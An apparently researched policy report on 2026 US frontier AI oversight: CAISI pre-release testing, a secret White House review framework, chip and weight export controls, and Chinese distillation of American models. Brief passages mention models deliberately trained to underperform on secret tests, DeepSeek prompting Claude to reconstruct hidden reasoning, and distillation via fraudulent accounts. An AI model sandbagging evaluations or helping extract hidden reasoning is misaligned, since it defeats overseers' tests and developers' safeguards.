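The government was testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May, names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the new signatories. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had since renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May, CAISI had completed more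 than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed. The public version of a model refuses many requests to write attack code, so testing it would show more about how well its refusals work than about how well it can hack. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to be done in classified settings.

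CAISI is part of NIST, a civilian agency that has only an advisory role in the new review. The agreements cover national security risks in general, have no threshold that a model must pass, and continue after release, while the order covers only the hacking ability of the strongest models in the weeks before partners get them.

The NSA's benchmarks and threshold are classified, and CAISI's testing is only somewhat more open. The Commerce Department announced who had signed agreements and roughly what they had agreed to, but the public sees few of CAISI's results on American models. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, ARY News carried a Reuters report that the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from a government site without explanation. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy,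 2026) mentions reports that the administration told CAISI, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments. If it did, the instruction cannot have covered everything, because CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July and helped write one on Kimi K3.

The division of labour may also be less sharp in practice. When the administration had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 in June, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). Officials had not yet finished the new framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it does, CAISI's staff may still be doing much of the work.

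### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had completed the framework by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details when they arrived for a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be right if the final text differed from the draft. The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

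Nearly everything outsiders know about the contents comes from people who were briefed on those meetings and then talked to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives these points:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of "national security risk".
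- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30 days the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office runs the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, in preference to early versions.

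If this is accurate, the framework differs from the order in at least two ways. The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, while "national security risks" could include much more. The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models.

The exclusion of open models is the more important of these, and its effect depends on how the threshold is set, which is not public. The UK AI Security Institute found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. If the threshold is a fixed level of that ability, open models would pass it within about half a year, and people could download them before any agency had examined them. If the threshold rises with the state of the art, open models would not reach it while they trail, so excluding them would make no difference. The exclusion does spare American open-weight developers a burden that their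 Chinese competitors don't have. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff of the chipmaker Nvidia attended the August meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. Nothing in the reporting shows that this affected the text.

If the government asks for nearly finished models, its test results will reflect what customers later receive, but a developer that learns of a serious problem two weeks before launch will have little time to fix it.

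OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer that says it has been through the review. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the voluntary review of the company's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its own "critical" category for cyber capability. Altman was speaking in an interview with Howard Lutnick, whose department can restrict exports of OpenAI's models, so he had reason to avoid criticizing the review. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was strengthening its work with the government on pre-release testing and information sharing, but this does not establish that any of its models has gone through the framework.

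*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the text as of 13 October. The administration does not appear to have published it since.

### An invented model from training to release

Suppose a company called Calder is finishing a closed model called Heron in early 2027 (both are invented). The table follows Heron through the process, based on the order and press reports about the framework.

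| Date | What happens | Required, invited or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Calder's own tests show that Heron can break into practice networks without help | The order does not require Calder to run such tests or to report the results |
| 10 February | Calder asks the government whether Heron is covered | Invited. Which office answers, and how quickly, is unknown |
| 1 March | Officials test Heron, and it passes the classified threshold | The order requires officials to have a test and a threshold. Whether they tell Calder the score is unknown |
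| 10 March | Calder gives agencies access to a nearly finished version | Invited, for up to 30 days |
| 20 March | Testers find that Heron can shut down a widely used hospital system | Unknown. The order has no rule on what follows |
| 1 April | Calder and officials agree on a list of trusted partners | Invited. The criteria are unknown, and so is who decides if they disagree |
| 9 April | The partners get Heron | Calder's decision, after the full 30 days |
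| 7 May | Calder releases Heron to the public | The order requires no permission. How long the partners should have had it is unknown |

Heron reaches the public 58 days after the access period starts on 10 March, with 30 days for the government and 28 for the partners. If the 30 days ran up to public release, Heron would have come out on 9 April. How much Calder loses from the wait depends on its other plans. If it needed until May to finish its own safety tests, it lost some staff time to the review. If Heron was ready to sell on 10 March, Calder lost up to 58 days of sales.

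Calder could also ignore the process and release Heron on 10 March without breaking any rule in the order. But it would be releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, without a review, in a country whose government had already used export controls against such models.

The hardest point for Calder is probably 20 March, when testers have found something alarming but the order gives them no power to stop the release. Calder doesn't know what they will do about it. If an official then asks for three more weeks, Calder has to guess the consequences of refusing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had this situation in mind in *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), when it asked whether the government might use the review timeline to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions.

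### The dispute over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. Developers already tune their models for well-known public tests. The tasks could also show a foreign intelligence service which attacks the NSA considers serious and how the NSA looks for them. Developers also have an interest in secrecy, since an unreleased model is among their most valuable trade secrets.

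The case for secrecy is weaker for the framework, which sets out how long agencies keep a model and what confidentiality terms they accept. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official did not claim that the framework was classified, and told Axios that the government was not obliged to "broadcast" everything unclassified. One part might still deserve protection, because thieves could use a list of the organisations that hold an unreleased hacking model to work out where to look for it.

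Most critics accept this distinction. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the White House AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They conceded that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but asked for its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that more public discussion would help the country keep its lead over China.

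Developers outside the August briefing are the most directly affected. Semafor noted that they might have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they had not seen. The coalition worried that rules known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies. Officials can also widen or narrow the review without public notice, as Davis Wright Tremaine observed, so a company that is exempt today may not be exempt next year. Even at a briefed company, the people who build a model may be unable to learn why officials consider it dangerous, because most staff at AI laboratories have no security clearance. The commentator in the LessWrong post thought these staff had a right to know how the system worked.

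On 3 August, before details of the framework were public, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials nine questions in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked what standards the administration used, which legal powers it relied on, who made the decisions, and how a company could appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their main argument was that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available will plan around the uncertainty, and some will choose Chinese models. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from June, when the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose sudden restrictions. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which has not so far been shown to cut off any customer.

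Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had early access in early August, with no published criteria for joining them. There is no evidence that officials abused the selection process, but an outsider could hardly find any while the criteria are secret.

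De Mooy proposes basing the review on export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits that trigger a licence, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company can check its product against these limits without learning how the NSA breaks codes. De Mooy would have the government do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review. She would also limit how long a review can take, allow release by default if time runs out, and require a written reason for any restriction.

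The analogy is imperfect because anyone can look up the length of a product's key, while testers have to estimate a model's hacking ability, and their results depend on the tasks they choose. De Mooy recognises that the obvious substitute, a limit on computing power, would have the same weaknesses as Biden's threshold. But the time limit and the default of release don't depend on measuring anything, and officials could publish them without revealing any of the tests.

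The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation admits that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

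Allied governments also lack information, and reporters could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked in August, and Britain did not respond. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments at all.

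## Export controls on models and on the chips that train them

Export controls are the main binding federal rules for frontier AI. They require government permission before a good, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The government's pre-release review, by contrast, is voluntary. Nearly all of the export controls for frontier AI apply to chips, and since November 2026 no entry on the control list has named AI models.

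### How a licence requirement works

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code and a technical description. For example, entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. An exporter checks whether its product fits an entry and whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country. If so, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.

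How much the license requirement restricts trade depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it is close to a ban, while case-by-case review can allow a large volume of trade. BIS can move a product from one policy to the other without changing its list entry.

A product that is not on the list usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran, to a buyer on the government's restricted list, or to a forbidden use such as building missiles. The controls also apply to resales, so a company in Singapore that resells an American chip to China needs permission just as a seller in California does. They cover many foreign-made chips too, if American technology was used to make them.

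U.S. regulations treat showing controlled source code or technical data to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows such material to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, their employer needs the same licence it would need to email the file to Beijing. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or people with asylum. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a control on training methods or weights could determine who may work on a model.

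BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a named product now needs a licence for certain destinations or customers. The letter can take effect the day it arrives, and BIS does not have to publish it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, disclosed in April 2025 that it had received such a letter about the H20, a chip it had designed to stay under the limits for China. Because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court, these letters are the quickest way for the government to bind an AI company and are hard to contest.

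### What it means to export a model

Export law developed around machines, blueprints and program code. It fits frontier models poorly because a foreigner can benefit from a model without having a copy.

Sending a file of model weights to a server in another country is an export, whether it goes by disk or over a network, and even if the developer owns the server. Whether the transfer needs a licence depends on whether the weights are on the control list, where they are going and who will receive them.

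When a user in Jakarta queries a model on a server in Oregon, the two exchange text but the weights stay on the server. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS also took the view that letting foreigners remotely use software on an American server was not an export as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On this reasoning, an ordinary query is not an export, but an answer that contained controlled technology, such as the production details of a listed engine part, might be one.

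The reasoning suits accounting software better than a model that can write attack code. A company selling accounting software mostly wants to protect its code, and foreign customers learn little about how to write such a program by using it. But a foreign intelligence service that can query a frontier model for attack code already has much of what it would want from the weights. It is also unclear how far BIS still holds the old view, since the Commerce Department used its export powers in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models, including Fable 5.

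The export regulations generally do not apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. A developer that emails its model's weights to a laboratory in Shanghai has made an export, and may need a licence if the laboratory is a restricted buyer. If the developer posts the weights for free download, the regulations no longer apply, even though every laboratory in China can then download them. This is partly because licensing cannot retrieve a file that is already public, and partly because of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether it also protects model weights, which are numbers that no person can read.

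### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration tried to control exports of both chips and model weights worldwide through the AI diffusion rule. Until then BIS had required chip licences mainly for China and other countries it considered risky. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes exceptions for low-risk destinations and for approved users that met security conditions. The reasoning was that chips could reach China from almost anywhere, so the government had to know where all of them went.

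The rule also created entry 4E091, the first on the list for model weights. It covered models with unpublished weights that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Biden had used the same threshold in 2023 to require reports to the government, but the new rule was stricter because developers would have needed permission to move the weights. It also set security conditions for storing the weights in countries where they might be stolen or passed on, so a developer that built a data centre in such a country to serve customers there would have had to guard the copy it kept there.

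Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute was below this threshold, so one of the best models of 2025 might have been exempt. Open-weight models were exempt no matter how much computing their developers used.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters 120 days to comply with the rule, until mid-May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of it, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026. Since the government never enforced the rule, nobody can show from experience whether it would have protected or damaged the American lead.

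### What now applies to weights

An American developer can now send the weights of its best closed model to its own data centre in Norway without a licence. Nothing on the control list clearly stops it from sending them to a civilian company in China either, although it would need a licence to send the chips that trained the model there. Under the general limits on exports, the developer still needs permission if the recipient is a restricted buyer or will put the model to a forbidden military use. A model built specially for hacking might also fall under an older entry for tools that deliver intrusion software. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending the developer a letter.

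This gap is smaller in practice than it looks, because the leading American companies do not want to give away their most valuable product. Closed weights are more likely to reach China through theft, which a licensing requirement does not prevent. Removing 4E091 therefore matters mainly because it also removed the security conditions for weights stored abroad, which would have made theft harder.

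### Chips for China in 2026

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened the limits several times. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell line, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS now reviews H200 applications case by case, while Blackwell chips remain off limits to China.

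In the first half of the year, the government approved more chip sales than took place. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve Nvidia H200 applications faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By July more Chinese buyers had licences, but deliveries were negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

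China's government was part of the reason, because it also decides case by case which H200s may enter the country. It let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Although deliveries were trivial in July, these allowances are substantial. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them have a theoretical capacity of about 10^20, and Biden's 2023 order made clusters of that size reportable.

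Chinese companies also had ways to get chips that BIS would not have licensed for China, such as buying them through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let such subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials disputed whether any gap had existed.

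Under the 2009 opinion, a company in Beijing could also legally rent access to a data centre in Malaysia full of chips that Nvidia could not have shipped to Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict this with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is opened to public comment afterwards. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS stated in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

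The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Operators must count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer across several sites.

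This limit is fairly tight for training. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 760 H200s would need about seven months to train Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to train GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the two models. But a Chinese developer could rent just under the limit from several unrelated operators without any of them needing a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The same chips can also train language models, so an operator has to know what its customer is running. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

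The government added a requirement for five countries where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This may help the United States keep its share of the cloud market, but it gives the Malaysian company a reason to consider Chinese chips.

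### The chip provisions of the defence bill

The executive branch made all these rules and can relax them as quickly as it tightened them. Some members of Congress want to limit that discretion. In July Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers were also moving to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

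House and Senate leaders agreed to put all three into the final bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. A senior House Republican released the text, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. The table compares the bill with the current rules, drawing mainly on *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Some of that article's details come from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official.

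| Subject | Rules in early December 2026 | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips for China | Licence required, which the administration could decide to grant | No exports for 18 months |
| H200 chips for China | BIS decides case by case | Outside the 18-month ban, but Congress gains power over advanced chip exports |
| Remote use by Chinese companies | Licence for chips going to foreign data centres that supply more than the threshold | Commerce must require a licence for remote access to AI chips |
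| Tracking of chips | Exporters check their customers | Companies must track chips to combat smuggling |
| Chipmaking equipment | Some advanced tools may still go to China | No American technology in exports of several of those tools, and pressure on allies to restrict sales |

The November rule applies when a chip is exported, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents remote access to chips in Virginia. A licence requirement for remote access could cover this, depending on how Commerce writes it.

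The bill is not yet law, but the House could vote on it within days of its release, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The equipment measure is milder than the version its sponsors first proposed, but McGuire says it would still stop sales that are legal today.

### Selling chips or denying them

Both sides in the chip dispute say they want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they mean different things by it. Those who favour sales mostly want American companies to have the largest share of the world market. Their opponents are more concerned with computing power and the military and commercial abilities it makes possible.

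Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, made the case for selling chips to China in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He wrote that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The argument is that programmers who learn on Nvidia chips write software for them, and moving that software to another make takes time. Chinese companies' spending also funds Nvidia's next design as long as they buy American. If they can't, the money goes to Huawei, which may later sell the resulting chips in countries that now buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's profit from this policy doesn't make the argument wrong. In an opinion piece, former congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to keep the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

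Huang also accepts a limit on sales. His second principle is that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and get more of them than any other country. This is consistent with present policy, which is roughly to sell the H200 to China but not Blackwell. The principle is harder to apply when factories cannot meet demand, because a production line making chips for Tencent could be making them for an American buyer.

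The case for denying China advanced chips rests on that scarcity. Chinese developers have talent, data and electricity, but find it hardest to get enough advanced chips. With fewer chips, they have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. Scott told Huang that if such chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". He cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on their models. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that nobody in either party wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Both statements appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

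The H200 licences partly tested the case for selling chips to China, and the result was poor. The United States offered the chips, but Beijing held back imports while Chinese manufacturers took over much of the market. James concluded that the offer had come too late for Nvidia. As supporters of sales can reply, years of American restrictions probably helped create those manufacturers' opportunity. That explains how China came to want independence, but it does not show that more sales would now reverse it. A buyer who knows the seller may cut off supplies will look for alternatives even while buying. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop sales, and each stoppage gives China another reason to make its own chips.

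Chip smuggling into China, however, suggests that Chinese chips are still no full substitute for Nvidia's, since people seldom smuggle what they can buy legally at home at the same quality. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

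The admission establishes that chips are leaking, but Huang's written statement contains no figure for how many. Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and may have diverted some to China. Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied giving her confidential information, and China has rejected the allegation of intelligence ties. In a closed interview with House investigators two days earlier, he had answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not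 recall* (2026).

The inquiry will reach the administration next. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). His department enforces the controls, so it may know more than Nvidia about where the chips went. Huang wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone, although Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect it.

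It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China, because no one can observe what would have happened without them. After four years of controls, the best public Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. Opponents of the controls can point to how small that gap is. Supporters can answer that it would have been even smaller without them, and that smuggling, subsidiaries and rented data centres kept the policy from having its full effect. But if such leaks are a lasting feature of the chip trade, this second argument weakens the supporters' case, because Congress should judge the policy by what leaky controls achieve.

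Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Denying China advanced chips hurts its AI developers now. The main drawback comes later, if Chinese chipmakers use their protected home market to catch up. People who expect the next two years of AI development to decide who is ahead will accept that risk, while those who expect a commercial contest lasting decades will worry more about losing Chinese customers. The defence bill's ban on Blackwell sales fits the shorter view, since it would lapse after 18 months unless Congress extended it.

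## Copying American models by distillation

Export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy but do little to stop them from distilling American models, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers. In September 2026, three U.S. security agencies accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their AI development. Several researchers think the agencies overrate its importance. No federal law forbids distillation as such.

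### How a developer distils a model

The stronger model is the "teacher" and the model in training is the "student". The developer first chooses an ability the student lacks, such as repairing faulty code, and prepares prompts that call for it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, wrote in *How distillation is used today* that a dataset may need about a million prompts and getting them is often the hardest part.

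Prompts used for distillation can look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that asks its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The developer then collects the teacher's answers. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful than results alone, but American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Developers also filter what they collect. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong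 University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

In training, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

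where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a 10 percent chance adds 2.3 to the total, and one to which it gave 90 percent adds only 0.1. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

In the original technique, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student model learns the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible next token. A paying customer of Claude sees only the chosen words, so a rival has to train its model on those.

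### What the student does and does not gain

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much ability distillation can transfer to a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
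|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little of it on the harder tests. GPQA offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The students had some mathematical ability before training on R1's answers, so the table overstates what they learned from that training.

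In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board until 2023, explained how distillation differs from stealing a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights, a file of perhaps several terabytes, has the whole model, while a distiller has only a sample of its behaviour and still needs a model of its own to train, as well as chips and skilled staff.

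Distillation works the same way whether or not the original model's owner agrees to it. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash, and companies mostly accept academics distilling commercial models for research. Ordinary customers use a model's answers for purposes other than training a model. American developers object when a competitor trains on their models' answers without permission, especially when it gets them through false accounts.

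Safeguards may not carry over either. A student model trained on useful answers about computer security may not learn which requests to refuse, and Anthropic thinks most illicitly distilled models will lack safeguards. Developers could add their own safeguards to these models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that Chinese models built partly from Western ones already have military and public security applications.

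### The companies' counts and the White House memo

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told lawmakers that Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on American work, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, account data that matched staff profiles, and reports from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

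In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about an even larger campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a limit on each account's use would catch little. The counts are Anthropic's own and depend on its judgement of which traffic was distillation.

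In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign actors, mostly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said the resulting models were similar and had a lower price but lacked the originals' full capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also expected the advantage to fade as American companies got better at detection.

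### The advisory of 8 September

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They wrote only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them.

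The agencies listed the American models that each company had used and the skills it wanted from them. They also said that resellers known as "transfer stations" hid where requests came from, teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and software switched to another way to reach the models when an American company blocked one.

Some of these details are doubtful. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still don't fit. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have used without an account. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5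 came out too late to have had an effect.

Millions of queries show that a company wanted the data, but not how much of its model's ability came from it. This is the main weakness in the agencies' argument that campaigns so large and sophisticated must be the core of the companies' work.

The agencies recommended, but did not require, that American developers watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and share what they find with other developers and cloud companies. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. The Next Web criticised this because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. Altering answers could also reduce the American lead in market share if foreign businesses came to doubt that American models were giving them their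 best answers.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

### The legal tools and their limits

Distillation is legal in itself, so the government and the companies have to challenge how a distiller got a model's answers or what it did with them.

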